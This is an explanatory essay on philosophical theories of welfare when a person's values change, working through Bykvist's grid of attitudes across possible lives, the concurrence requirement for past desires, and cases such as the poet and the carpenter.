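# Welfare under changing selves: what is good for a person whose values change

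## Why is it hard to say what is good for a person whose values change?

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It differs from moral worth, because giving to charity may be a good deed without making the giver's own life go any better. On many accounts, welfare depends at least partly on what the person wants, enjoys or cares about. These attitudes change with things such as age, work, illness and migration, and it is then unclear which of them should be used to judge how well the person's life is going. The question matters to anyone facing a large decision and to anyone trying to help, such as a doctor, a relative, a government or the designer of an AI assistant.

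*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) illustrates the difficulty with two cases. In the first, you are a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and moving to Sweden to play the folk fiddle for a living. Whichever life you choose, you will come to prefer it. In the second, you are deciding whether to marry, and you will come to prefer the option you reject. If you marry, you will adopt demanding ideals about marriage, find that your own falls short of them, and prefer to be single. If you stay single, your standards will stay relaxed and you will prefer to be married.

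It is hard to say which life is better for you when your later preferences depend on which one you choose. In the career case, you will later approve of whichever choice you made, and in the marriage case, you will regret it. To rank the two lives, you seem to need a standard that doesn't depend on either, but your later preferences depend on which life you lead. Your preferences at the time of the decision don't obviously settle the question either, since they are just one more set, and you hold them before you have lived either life.

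Cases of this kind go back at least to *Prudence* (Bricker 1980), which starts from the idea that a person's conception of the good at one time may clash radically with their conception of it at another. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a case similar to the marriage story but more familiar. Cheragh is deciding whether to write the novel she has had in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so high that the book could not meet them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

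### What makes a life go well

How hard the question is depends on what makes a life good. Philosophers usually divide theories of this into hedonism, desire-based theories and objective lists. The division comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's definitions while arguing for a broader classification.

On a desire-based theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The view owes much of its standing to welfare economics, because economists can observe choices, while pleasure is hard to measure, especially across different people. But suppose someone would prefer the single life if they were married, and married life if they were single. Which life is better for them then depends on which set of wants we use. This doesn't help someone deciding whether to marry, who wants to know which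 life would be better for them, not just better relative to one set of wants.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so they can avoid much of this difficulty. They can compare the Oxford life with the Swedish one by adding up the pleasure and pain in each. The philosopher's low opinion of fiddling doesn't count separately, and the spouse's disappointment counts as one pain among the others.

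Appealing to pleasure avoids the problem only if pleasure is a feeling, like warmth, that a person can have more or less of regardless of their standards. Some philosophers instead define pleasure as an experience that the person wants to continue, and on that definition, how much pleasure a person has depends on what they want. The problem also returns if we move from pleasure to a richer notion of happiness. *Happiness in a Flux?* targets the popular account on which being happy includes judging that your life measures up to your standards. On that account, someone whose standards would change on becoming a parent cannot say straightforwardly whether they would be happier with or without children.

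Hedonists, too, face objections to their way of avoiding the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the best-known one, Robert Nozick's experience machine. For the rest of your life, and without your knowing it, the machine would give you whatever experiences you think most valuable, such as that of writing a great novel. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely seem to do them. This objection isn't decisive, because a hedonist can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so it is useful to believe that novels and friendships have independent worth, whether or not they do. But hedonism faces a more specific objection when a person's values may change. If a pill would turn the philosopher into someone who got slightly more pleasure from staring at a wall, the hedonist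 would have to call that an improvement.

On an objective-list theory, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Because the list stays the same while the person changes, it seems to provide the fixed standard that the two stories lack. But some of the most plausible items on such lists depend on a person's attitudes. These include autonomy, which is living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, and success in one's rational aims, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon counts among the things that make a life go well. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, then lost that desire completely and wanted to do particle physics instead. If success in her aims is good for her, we still need to know which aims count. Another objection to objective-list theories is that it is élitist to tell people that something is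 good for them when they neither want it nor enjoy it. A defender can accept this charge, since a theory may be both élitist and true.

Many accept part of the complaint and hold a mixed view, on which a good life must be both worthwhile and endorsed by the person living it. A worthwhile life that leaves its owner cold would then not count as good. Nor would the life of John Rawls's imaginary mathematician, who is brilliant, fully informed and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, even though he endorses it. But more than one life can meet both conditions. If being married and being single are equally worthy, as Bykvist supposes, and preference breaks the tie, it is again unclear whether to use the preference the person would have if married or the one they would have if single.

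The problem extends beyond the view that welfare is getting what you want. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, calls a theory "attitude-sensitive" if the match between a person's attitudes and their life makes at least some difference to how good the life is for them. Any such theory faces the problem. Only a strict hedonism of felt pleasure, or a list of goods that ignores the person's attitudes altogether, avoids it, and few people find either easy to accept.

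### Preference, favouring and utility

Arguments about changing values depend on distinctions that the loose phrase "what a person wants" obscures. A preference is a comparative attitude, wanting one thing more than another, so you can prefer tea to coffee without liking either. Favouring is a positive attitude to a thing taken by itself, such as a love of living by the sea. On Bykvist's rough account, to favour something is to tend to bring it about, to be glad of it, or to see it in a good light. Disfavouring is the reverse, and indifference lies in between.

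Bykvist uses a headache to show why it matters whether wanting something is more than preferring it to its absence. Most people dislike headaches and feel little about their absence, though nearly everyone prefers not having one. If wanting something were just preferring it to its absence, every hour without a headache would satisfy a want and so add something positively good to your life. You could even improve your life by cultivating more wants of that sort.

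Bykvist argues that two appealing rules about welfare can contradict each other when a person's attitudes vary from life to life. Under the first rule, the person's preferences determine which of two lives is better for them, and under the second, a life is good for them if they favour it. Bykvist proposes to judge each life only by the attitudes the person would have while living it.

Economists and decision theorists usually work with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that the person values more. A learner driver in Pettigrew's book assigns 8 to practising and getting a licence, and 2 to doing neither. Doubling these utilities and adding one gives 17 and 5, which describe the same person equally well. It therefore makes no sense to say that the driver values the first outcome four times as much as the second. Temperature scales work the same way, since 20 and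 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 68 is not twice 50. A change of scale preserves only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

This freedom to choose a scale is harmless for one person at one time, but it causes difficulty when values change. To claim that you would like your life more as a fiddler than as a philosopher, we need a common scale for both attitudes, and neither set of numbers provides one.

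### What counts as a change of values

People often choose differently from one day to the next without any change in what they value. Someone who picks up an umbrella after reading the forecast has learned something about the weather but cares about staying dry as much as before. But new information may not explain every apparent change of value, and even a fully informed person's wishes could change. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's rational preferences as those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, but Bykvist points out that what you would care about under those conditions still depends on your psychological make-up. A fiddler and a philosopher could agree on every fact about Oxford and Sweden and still want different lives.

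Changes in mood or passing taste differ from changes in values. Pettigrew imagines liking lemon sorbet on Monday and chocolate ice cream by Friday. If he chooses on Monday what to eat on Friday, he should obviously choose the chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating all week, and only the food that gives him that pleasure changes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it, "and I hate it!" The joke depends on treating a change of taste as if it were a change of values.

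The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried something similar in 1977, when they sought to explain addiction and the power of advertising without assuming that tastes change. But it is hard to explain every case this way, because one has to find something the person values throughout. Pettigrew's Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values conformity only a little more than directing herself, but she expects police work to make her value conformity far more. The one thing she plausibly values throughout is getting what she prefers at the time. If that were her only real value, she should accept any change in herself, however drastic, that would leave her new wishes slightly better satisfied than her old ones. Pettigrew objects that this gives her present values too little weight, and asks what it would mean to value something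 if one were so ready to drop it. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to treat Aneri's case as a real change of values.

Such changes also differ in their causes. Some simply happen to a person, as with ageing or Alzheimer's disease. Others follow from the person's own choice to pursue a career, marry or have a child, or from someone else's choice, as when parents adopt a child or a surgeon gives a deaf patient hearing. These causes can overlap. Pettigrew's short essay *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the country they move to. Such a shift follows partly from the emigrant's choice to move and partly from the influence of the people there.

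The cause matters because it determines who, if anyone, has a decision to make. People don't decide whether to age, but they can plan for it. Pettigrew's Erik could pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, but presumably he should decline. In the career and marriage cases, by contrast, the person who chooses a life also chooses the values by which they will later judge it. Some of these choices are harder still because they lead to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person's values and teach them something they could not have known beforehand.

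Philosophers often describe these changes in terms of a person's past, present and future "selves". A self, in this sense, is a person during a period in which their values stay the same. Bykvist explains that saying your self at some time prefers one thing to another is only a convenient way of saying that you prefer it at that time. The fiddler and the philosopher in the career case must both be you, since the question is which life would be better for you.

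Pettigrew makes heavier use of the word "selves", treating a person as a collective whose members are their different selves. This is related to an old dispute about what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that rival views of personal identity support different moral claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the common thought that I have reason for special concern about some future person only if he will be me. If a deep enough change of values ended one person and began another, the earlier person might have no reason for special concern about the later one. Describing a person as having different selves does not settle whether any change is that deep.

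### Welfare, prudence and assistance

Three questions are easily confused here: what would be good for the person, what it is rational for the person to choose, and what someone who wants to help should aim at. Answering the first helps answer the other two but does not settle either.

Take the person's own choice. Prudence is the part of practical reason concerned with one's own welfare over one's whole life, and Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, puts the marriage case as a question about prudence: what is it prudentially right to do when your action will shape your preferences? Even someone who knew exactly what makes a life good would have to act without knowing how either life would turn out, so they might choose sensibly and fare badly. The standard theory of rational choice handles that uncertainty by weighting utilities by probabilities. For the learner driver:

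value of practising = P(licence, if practising) × U(practising and getting a licence) + P(no licence, if practising) × U(practising and getting no licence)

The driver should take whichever option scores highest. The formula uses only one utility function, U. Aneri has one now and will have another if she joins the police, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

Rational choice also involves more than prudence. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He favours this now, but he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. His values will change and he faces a hard choice, but that choice has little to do with his own welfare.

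According to the philosopher Stephen Darwall, something contributes to a person's welfare if one ought to want it for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. But wanting something for her sake doesn't entitle a helper to bring it about. Suppose your sister believes, correctly, that you would be better off in Sweden. She may tell you so, but she may not hide the letter from Oxford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications by itself, so one could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still support a strict ban on interfering with how others live.

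Public bodies face a further demand because they act for many people at once. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* argues that, in a pluralistic society, a standard of welfare for questions of justice should be one in which each person can recognise, as far as is reasonable, the things they want for themselves and the importance they give to them. This requirement limits which standards a government may appeal to, and even a true theory of welfare might fail it. It is harder to meet when people's wants change, and harder still when the help itself changes them. For example, a surgeon who gives a deaf patient hearing changes what the patient cares about, and one can then judge the operation by the patient's wishes from before it or after it.

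## Do past and future wishes count towards how well a life goes?

Changes in a person's wishes cause trouble for desire-based theories of welfare. The philosopher Richard Brandt once defended such a theory but gave it up for this reason. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), Brandt objected that a person may now want something they did not want in the past and will later wish had never happened. We can't follow the advice to satisfy someone's desires until we know which desires to include, and Brandt came to think there was no satisfactory way to decide.

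In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) imagines that since childhood you have wanted rock and roll at your fiftieth birthday party, but from a week before the party onwards you want easy listening instead. If every desire counts, the decades of wanting rock and roll seem to outweigh the new desire, so your friends would do you more good by booking the rock band. Heathwood objects that this amounts to force-feeding people things they no longer want. Counting only what you want at the moment of decision doesn't solve the problem either. If you want pushpin (an old children's game) today but will want poetry for the rest of your life, giving you pushpin permanently instead of poetry would not benefit you.

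Idealised preferences, those of a fully informed person who reasons well, can change too, so counting only these doesn't solve the problem. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, Sarch (2013) suggests that a simple liking for variety may be one cause of such changes.

### Wanting now and wanting later

R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), classified preferences by when a person has them and which time they concern. A now-for-now preference is what I want now for now, such as a drink when I am thirsty. A now-for-then preference is what I want now for later, such as a child's wish for a rock band at their fiftieth birthday party. A then-for-then preference is what I will want later for that same time, such as easy listening on the day of the party. Hare's account of happiness includes only now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, so it excludes the child's wish. On this account, the happiest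 person is the one who most has, at each time, what they prefer at that time.

Heathwood's solution to Brandt's problem is similar. Under the concurrence requirement, getting something benefits a person only if they want it at the time they have it. So easy listening is the better choice for the party, and poetry is better than pushpin, because one day of frustration matters little compared with years of getting what you want. Heathwood adds that the old wish is still useful evidence, since what people used to want is often a decent guide to what they want now.

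The requirement also fits the main reason for holding a desire-based theory, which is that what is good for a person should engage them. Someone who gets what they stopped wanting years ago may be as unmoved as someone who gets an item from a philosopher's list of objective goods. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives the example of Gary, who loves Japanese culture at 21 and joins a Japanese company in the hope that it will send him to Japan. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, though he doesn't dislike the idea. When he is thirty, the company posts him to Japan for two years. Choo's intuition is that living there does not in itself make Gary any better off. This is a clearer test than the birthday party because Gary is indifferent, so we can't explain the intuition by his hating what he gets.

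One can also set past wishes aside without holding a desire-based theory. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, argues that what will be good for someone later depends on what they and the world are like then, not on what they want now or used to want. Hawkins imagines Sharon, a painter with recurrent depression who thinks she must endure her illness to be creative and fears that medication would make her shallow. The medication would end her career as an artist, but it would also lift her depression, and she would find equally fulfilling work, form lasting relationships and be glad of the change. Hawkins thinks it plausible that the medication would be good for Sharon even though she doesn't want it, but concedes that the view, without qualification, seems to imply that too many drastic changes are good for people.

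### Reasons to count past wishes

People act on wishes that are no longer held, for instance when they carry out wills or follow the wishes of the dead about their remains. Parfit argued that death should make no difference to whether a wish counts. In his example, he wants to be a successful parent and his efforts fail, but he is in exile and never finds out. If the failure is still bad for him, it is hard to see why his death would change that, since death only guarantees that he will never know. Dorsey quotes this argument in *Desire-Satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (2013), which defends the view that satisfying a past desire can benefit the person who had it.

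But Parfit's parent dies without giving up his wish, so the argument gives stronger support for counting the wishes of the dead than for counting wishes that people have abandoned. Our respect for the dead may not depend on their welfare. Choo reports that Dorsey explains that respect by reasons of friendship.

*Prudence* describes a harder case, in which a man devotes his whole life to producing a masterpiece that will bring him fame after his death. Just as he finishes it, he falls fatally ill. In his last moments, and not on a whim, he stops caring about posthumous fame and would rather not send the manuscript to a publisher. Bricker thinks prudence requires him to take his earlier wishes into account. The case is persuasive partly because the change of mind is so brief compared with the ambition it replaces.

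Bricker also describes a man who achieves every goal of his youth and in old age looks back on them with disgust. Many people would say his disgust makes his life go worse. Yet if only wishes about the present count, it makes no difference, because it is about the past. Sarch therefore argues that a desire-based theory should also include wishes about other times, and calls this view "weak concurrentism".

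Heathwood considers a compromise in which wishes about the past count, but wishes about the future that have since lapsed do not. Suppose you want for years to go skydiving on your fortieth birthday, but when the day comes you are strongly averse to it. It seems better for you to stay on the ground. But if you would then spend years wishing you had jumped, perhaps it was in your interest to force yourself to do it. This difference may be because we can often be aware that a wish about the past has come true, but cannot yet experience the fulfilment of a wish about the future.

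Counting every past wish at full strength has its own problems. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who has inherited the family house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If only the strength of her preferences matters, Tom should keep the house, although neither of them now wants him to. A more extreme example compares a world of living beings who get the experiences they want with a world where everyone has died but many of their past wishes have come true. If those past wishes were strong enough, the empty world would count as better.

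Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that a wish can be fulfilled even after the person no longer has it, because fulfilment only requires that the desired event occur, as Brandt himself held. Tom can fulfil his sister's old wish by keeping the house, but it is unclear whether doing so would be of any value to her.

### The poet and the carpenter

Much depends on whether past wishes count. Suppose someone at 20 wants, with strength 8, to be a poet at 40. At 40, they want, with strength 5, to be a carpenter, and no longer care about being a poet. Assume that they can't be both, that they would want to be a carpenter at 40 whichever life they were leading, and that the two strengths are on a common scale.

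If all desires count equally, the poet's life scores 8 and the carpenter's life scores 5, so it is better for them to be a poet. If only concurrent desires count, the poet's life scores 0 and the carpenter's still scores 5, so carpentry wins. A compromise is to multiply the strength of the past desire by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

poet's life = 8 × *w*

carpenter's life = 5

The two lives are equally good when *w* = 5/8, a discount of 37.5 per cent. With a smaller discount the poet's life is better, and with a larger one the carpenter's is. Compounded over the twenty years, this is a discount of only about 2.3 per cent a year. The lives are still equally good at *w* = 5/8 if a frustrated desire also counts as a loss equal to its strength, since the poet's life then scores 8*w* − 5 and the carpenter's scores 5 − 8*w*.

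One compromise is to discount past desires, but Sarch notes that one can construct a problem case whatever the rate. If past desires had a weight of only 0.1, a wish at 20 with strength 60 would still contribute 6, and the person would be better off in a life they no longer want. Discounting makes such results rarer, but anyone who found the original result wrong should find this one wrong too.

The example also leaves out how long each desire lasts. If the wish to be a poet lasted 18 years and the wish to be a carpenter has lasted two, adding up their strengths year by year gives 144 for poetry and 10 for carpentry. Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether duration matters in its own right.

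Bricker takes into account how long a person holds a preference, but warns against simply adding up scores over time. Suppose a man with incurable cancer can either die at 50 or live to 51 through a year of severe decline. Throughout his life, he scores the longer life at 100 and the shorter one at 101. Adding one score per year makes the longer life better, by 5,100 to 5,050, although he never prefers it. Bricker therefore averages the scores over the person's life, which gives the longer life 100 and the shorter one 101.

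### Conditional wishes and lasting ideals

Many apparent conflicts between earlier and later wishes disappear once we ask what the earlier wish was for. In Bricker's example, you order a large meal and want dessert afterwards, but by the end you are too full to want it. Your wish for dessert was conditional on its own persistence, meaning you wanted dessert later only if you still wanted it then. Skipping dessert therefore leaves that wish neither thwarted nor unfulfilled.

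The poet's wish may be conditional in the same way. If the 20-year-old wanted to write poetry at 40 only if they still cared about it, being a poet at 40 after they had stopped caring would not fulfil that wish. The poet's life then scores 0 whatever the weight of past desires, and the carpenter's life scores higher even without the concurrence requirement. Much of what people want for their future is probably conditional in this way.

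Preferences that express ideals, however, do not seem to be conditional in this way, as Bykvist observes in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (2003), which Sarch quotes. Bricker suggests testing whether a preference is conditional by imagining that we ask the person beforehand. If someone had asked the young writer whether an older self with different values should decide what happened to the manuscript, he would probably have said "definitely not". Choo gives the example of a husband who wants to take care of his wife in old age whether or not he still wants to by then.

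A common example in this debate is the dying atheist, who has rejected religion all his life but asks for a priest at the end. If his earlier wish to be left alone by priests was an ideal, it didn't lapse when he changed his mind, and the two wishes really do conflict. One might try to remove the conflict by supposing that the atheist never wanted a request to count if he made it only because he was old and confused. Sarch replies that we can describe a case in which the late wish has no such condition.

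The strength of a wish does not show which kind it is. Two 20-year-olds may each have a wish of strength 8 to be a poet, one because they expect to enjoy it and the other because they think a life without poetry would betray what matters most. Only the second is likely to want to be a poet even if they later lose the desire.

Still, if we know that a wish is unconditional, we know only what would fulfil it. A defender of the concurrence requirement can agree that the poet's life fulfils the earlier ideal but deny that this makes the person at 40 better off. According to Sarch, Bykvist himself thinks a wish about another time needs "inside support", which means it has to match what the person wants at that time. This seems right for welfare. A person may have reasons of loyalty or integrity to honour an old ideal, and may even have promised to, but doing so need not make their life go better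 for them.

### When would the benefit occur?

Anyone who thinks that fulfilling a lapsed wish can benefit a person has to say when the benefit occurs. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* notes that we judge how well a person is faring at a particular moment as well as over a whole life. If being a poet at 40 benefits someone because they wanted it at 20, are they better off at 20 or at 40?

Both answers have a problem. At 40 the person no longer cares about poetry, so it is odd to say that they are better off then. Dorsey therefore places the benefit at the time of the desire. In Dorsey's example, someone wants in 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012, but becomes averse to the idea in 2011 and has to make the climb anyway. On this view, the climb makes 2010 a better year for them. The view avoids saying that people benefit from something at a time when they don't care about it, but it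 implies that later events can change how well off a person was before.

Donald Bruckner defends this kind of backward dependence by pointing out that it is familiar elsewhere. A shooting counts as a killing only if the victim later dies of the wound. Likewise, if Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, then it is already true in 2025 that she will get what she wants. Choo replies that it would also have been true in 1999 that Eve was going to want this and get it, yet nobody would say her desire was satisfied in 1999. If a truth about her future desire isn't enough for the desire to be satisfied in 1999, it is unclear why a truth about her future pregnancy should be enough in 2025.

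Choo relies on two principles: you benefit at a time only if you have the relevant desire then, and only once everything needed for the benefit has happened. At 20 the would-be poet has the desire but is not yet a poet, and at 40 they are a poet but have lost the desire, so there is no time at which they benefit.

A wish about the past can meet both conditions. In Choo's example, Helen sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and, looking at old photographs, wishes she had sung well back then. Choo holds that if she did sing well, she benefits at fifty, when she has the wish. The strict form of the concurrence requirement excludes this benefit, because Helen did not want to sing well when she was singing karaoke.

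The table applies the main views to a person who is a poet at 40 but doesn't care about it at the time.

| View | Wanted it at 20 | Comes at 60 to wish for it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at the time of the desire | Benefit at 20 | Benefit at 60 |
| Benefit at the time of the event | Benefit at 40 | Benefit at 40 |
| Benefit at whichever time is later | Benefit at 40 | Benefit at 60 |
| Benefit at both times taken together | At 20 and 40 jointly | At 40 and 60 jointly |
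| Choo | No benefit | Benefit at 60 |
| Strict concurrence requirement | No benefit | No benefit |

One could also say that the benefit has no date. Choo finds this odd, because both the wish and its fulfilment have dates.

The evidence for all these views is mostly intuitions about cases, and Choo acknowledges that not everyone shares the intuitions about both Gary and Helen. Helen's case seems the weaker, since she never finds out how well she sang. Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds to the concurrence requirement the condition that the person believe they are getting what they want, so it also rules out any benefit to Helen.

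Heathwood prefers a theory on which welfare consists in believing that you are getting what you want, and that belief can be about the future. A 20-year-old who confidently expects to be a poet benefits at 20 from looking forward to it, whatever happens later. The theory keeps some of the appeal of Dorsey's view, since the wish does the person some good while they have it, but it doesn't require that events at 40 change how well off they were at 20.

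### Does the timing of a benefit matter?

Temporal neutrality is the claim that the timing of a benefit does not affect its weight. It is widely accepted for the present and the future. Dorsey's *Prudence and past selves* (2018) treats it as a platitude that a person should give up a little welfare now for a larger benefit later. Neutrality about the past is more controversial. Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, even if it hurt just as much. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* calls this "future-bias" and lists several philosophers, including Heathwood, who think it is at least rationally permissible.

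Future-bias matters most to those who think later events can benefit a person's past self. Suppose Dorsey is right that being a poet at 40 would benefit the person at 20. If past benefits weigh as much as present ones, the 40-year-old seems to have more reason to write poems for their younger self's sake than to become the carpenter they now want to be. Dorsey admits that a similar conclusion, that someone ought to play the organ today because it would benefit them yesterday, "seems wild". A future-biased person can ignore such benefits. But as Sarch argues, caring more about your present self, whose experiences are more vivid to you, doesn't show that serving that self produces the most welfare over your whole life.

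Defenders of the concurrence requirement can avoid this difficulty and still be neutral about time. They can give a benefit the same weight whether it comes at 20, 40 or 80, and deny only that fulfilling a lapsed wish is a benefit. Bricker argues in *Prudence* that a prudent person views their life from a temporally neutral standpoint and so must take the unconditional preferences of earlier selves into account. That follows only if fulfilling those preferences is good for the person, which is the point in dispute. The argument also doesn't settle how someone should weigh their past and future selves when making a choice, since prudence may not be the only thing that matters to it.

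Under neutrality, the wish to be a carpenter that the 20-year-old will have at 40 already counts at its full strength of 5 in judging what would be good for them, although they don't feel it yet. So if they have a fair idea that their tastes may change in this way, they have a reason to learn some woodwork, even if all they want now is to write.

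## How can two lives be compared when each brings its own standard?

The would-be poet will want to be a carpenter at 40 whichever life they lead, so they can plan around that wish. The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden can't, because their preferences would depend on which life they chose. Bykvist studies such choices with a simple model that leaves out change over time. In each possible life, the person holds the same attitudes with the same strength throughout, and all the lives are equally long. These attitudes are about whole lives, so a marriage counts only through the person's attitude to the life that contains it. Bykvist also assumes that we have already set aside any attitudes that are irrational or not really the person's own.

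### Bykvist's grid

Each row of the grid lists the attitudes that a person would have while leading one life. Each column lists all the attitudes that they might have towards one life. A positive number means that they favour the life, a negative number that they disfavour it, and zero that they are indifferent. The career case could look like this:

| | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
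| Attitudes held in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes held in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

In Oxford, the philosopher would feel neutral about their life and dislike the idea of living in Sweden. In Sweden, they would like both lives but prefer the one in Sweden. In the marriage case, you would instead prefer the life you didn't choose. If you marry, you rate being married at −2 and being single at 0. If you stay single, you rate being married at 8 and being single at 6.

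So far, the numbers show only how the person ranks the lives within each row, and whether they favour each life, disfavour it or are indifferent to it. Bykvist doesn't yet assume that an 8 in one row represents a stronger attitude than a 6 in another.

### Two principles that conflict

Bykvist then considers two principles that a desire-based theorist would want to hold. According to World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. According to Dominance, if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her. Dominance looks very modest because it applies only where both possible selves agree. This excludes the career and marriage cases, where the preference switches.

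The two principles contradict each other in what Bykvist calls Case 4, where w1 and w2 are the two possible lives:

| Case 4 | Life in w1 | Life in w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held in w1 | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes held in w2 | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist attaches no story to these numbers, but they could describe a woman deciding whether to leave her village (w1) for a city (w2). If she stays, the village leaves her cold and she mildly dislikes the thought of the city. If she moves, she becomes someone who likes most places. She is fond of her life in the city, but thinks she would have liked the village even more. The contradiction then follows in six steps:

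1. In w1 she is indifferent to her life there, so by World-Bound Well-Being that life is not good for her.
2. In w2 she favours her life there, so by World-Bound Well-Being that life is good for her.
3. She can't be better off in a life that is not good for her than in one that is.
4. So her life in w1 is not better for her than her life in w2.
5. She prefers w1 to w2 in w1 (0 against −2) and also in w2 (8 against 6), so by Dominance her life in w1 is better for her.
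6. So her life in w1 both is and is not better for her than her life in w2.

The argument depends only on the order of the numbers within each row and whether they are above zero, so we can't block it by denying that the strength of different selves' attitudes can be compared. Adopting a mixed view, on which a good life must be both worthwhile and endorsed, doesn't help either. If the village and the city are equally worthwhile, such a view will tend to accept both principles for this choice.

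### Better-informed, relative and actual preferences

The woman's two possible selves could want different lives even if both were fully informed. A more promising approach requires each self to know how her attitudes would change, too. Someone who wants to marry, and learns that they would not like being married, may see no point in marrying and lose the wish. But this works only for wishes that people want fulfilled on the condition that they still have them, and not for a wish that rests on an ideal, such as the sanctity of marriage.

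The selves would agree if we defined their ideal attitudes as those of someone who knows all the facts about value and cares only about what is objectively desirable. But objective desirability would then determine what is good for the person, and the attitudes would make no difference. They couldn't even break ties between equally desirable lives, because the idealised person would be indifferent between them.

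Another answer is that a life is good or bad only relative to one row of the grid. Relative to the attitudes in w1, neither life is good for the woman, and relative to those in w2, both are. This is consistent, but Bykvist objects that we want to know what is good for her, not just what is good relative to this or that attitude. A relativist could reply that there is nothing more to know. Still, the proposal gives little help to someone who has to choose. Both rows rank w1 above w2, so a woman who consulted both would stay in the village, in a life that does not appeal to her. In the career case, the two rows rank the lives differently.

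We could instead use the attitudes that the person actually has. If you go to Oxford, your actual preferences favour the philosopher's life, so that life is better for you, and if you go to Sweden, they favour the fiddler's life, so that one is better. Which life is better for you then depends on which you choose, so you would have to know what you will choose before you could work out what to choose. Bykvist argues that you could not then deliberate, because someone who already believes they will go to Oxford has nothing left to decide. You could look for a choice that you would still endorse after making it, but the career case has two such choices and the marriage case has none.

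Bricker's *Prudence* gives a more drastic case against relying on actual preferences. Suppose a man can take a pill at the beginning of his life that will make him the willing slave of a wicked master. His life will be miserable, with negative utility by his own standards, but the pill will also make him always prefer what happens to what might have happened. Without the pill, his life would have positive utility. If his actual preferences set the standard, taking the pill guarantees that he leads the best life open to him. Bricker concludes that preferring your life to the alternatives doesn't show that you chose well.

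One could stop the standard from shifting by letting "actual" refer only to the preferences people have in the real world, whatever life we are judging. But then we couldn't say how well life would have gone for a child a couple might have had but didn't, since that child has no preferences in the real world. We would also have to judge a person's other possible lives by their present tastes, however different their tastes would have been in those lives. Much of the appeal of a desire-based theory is that it takes account of such differences.

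### Using comparisons alone

Many economists would simply give up World-Bound Well-Being, because they think we can only say that one life is better or worse than another, and not that a life is good. They can then keep Dominance and conclude that the woman in Case 4 is better off in the village. They might add that in the city she would regret not having stayed. But Bykvist's Case 5 contains no regret:

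| Case 5 | Life in w1 | Life in w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held in w1 | −20 | −20 |
| Attitudes held in w2 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a person would be indifferent between two lives whichever one she led, though she would detest the first if she led it and love the second if she led it. If only comparative attitudes count, the two lives must be equally good for her. This seems to me the clearest case against judging by comparisons alone.

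Dominance also runs into trouble without World-Bound Well-Being. Bykvist describes three lives that a person would rank differently depending on which one they led. These numbers fit the rankings:

| | Life in w1 | Life in w2 | Life in w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held in w1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attitudes held in w2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attitudes held in w3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The person prefers w1 to w2 in both w1 and w2, so by Dominance w1 is better than w2. In the same way, w2 is better than w3, and w3 is better than w1. The preferences within each row are consistent, but applying Dominance to them produces a circle, so none of the three lives is best. The example also rules out the compromise of applying Dominance only to lives that the person would favour while leading them. That would avoid the contradiction in Case 4, but here all nine numbers are positive, so the circle remains.

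### Adding up columns and counting regret

Adding up each column of the grid would count every possible self's attitude to each life, but it doesn't compare the lives correctly. We can't include every logically possible attitude, because there are infinitely many, and for every liking there is a dislike of equal strength. Even if we include only the selves that the person could really become, both columns in Case 5 add up to 0, so the life she would hate and the life she would love count as equally good.

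Adding a third life can also reverse the order of the first two. Suppose that in both w1 and w2 a person would give 0 to w1 and 20 to w2. Clearly w2 is better for them. Now suppose a third life, w3, is also possible, in which they would give 50 to w1 and 5 to w2. The totals become 50 for w1 and 45 for w2, so w1 now ranks higher. It is hard to see why attitudes the person would have only in w3 should decide between the other two lives. Bricker rejects pooling for a similar reason. For every mistake you might have made, there is a possible version of you who made it, and it is unclear why you should care what all these people would think of your life.

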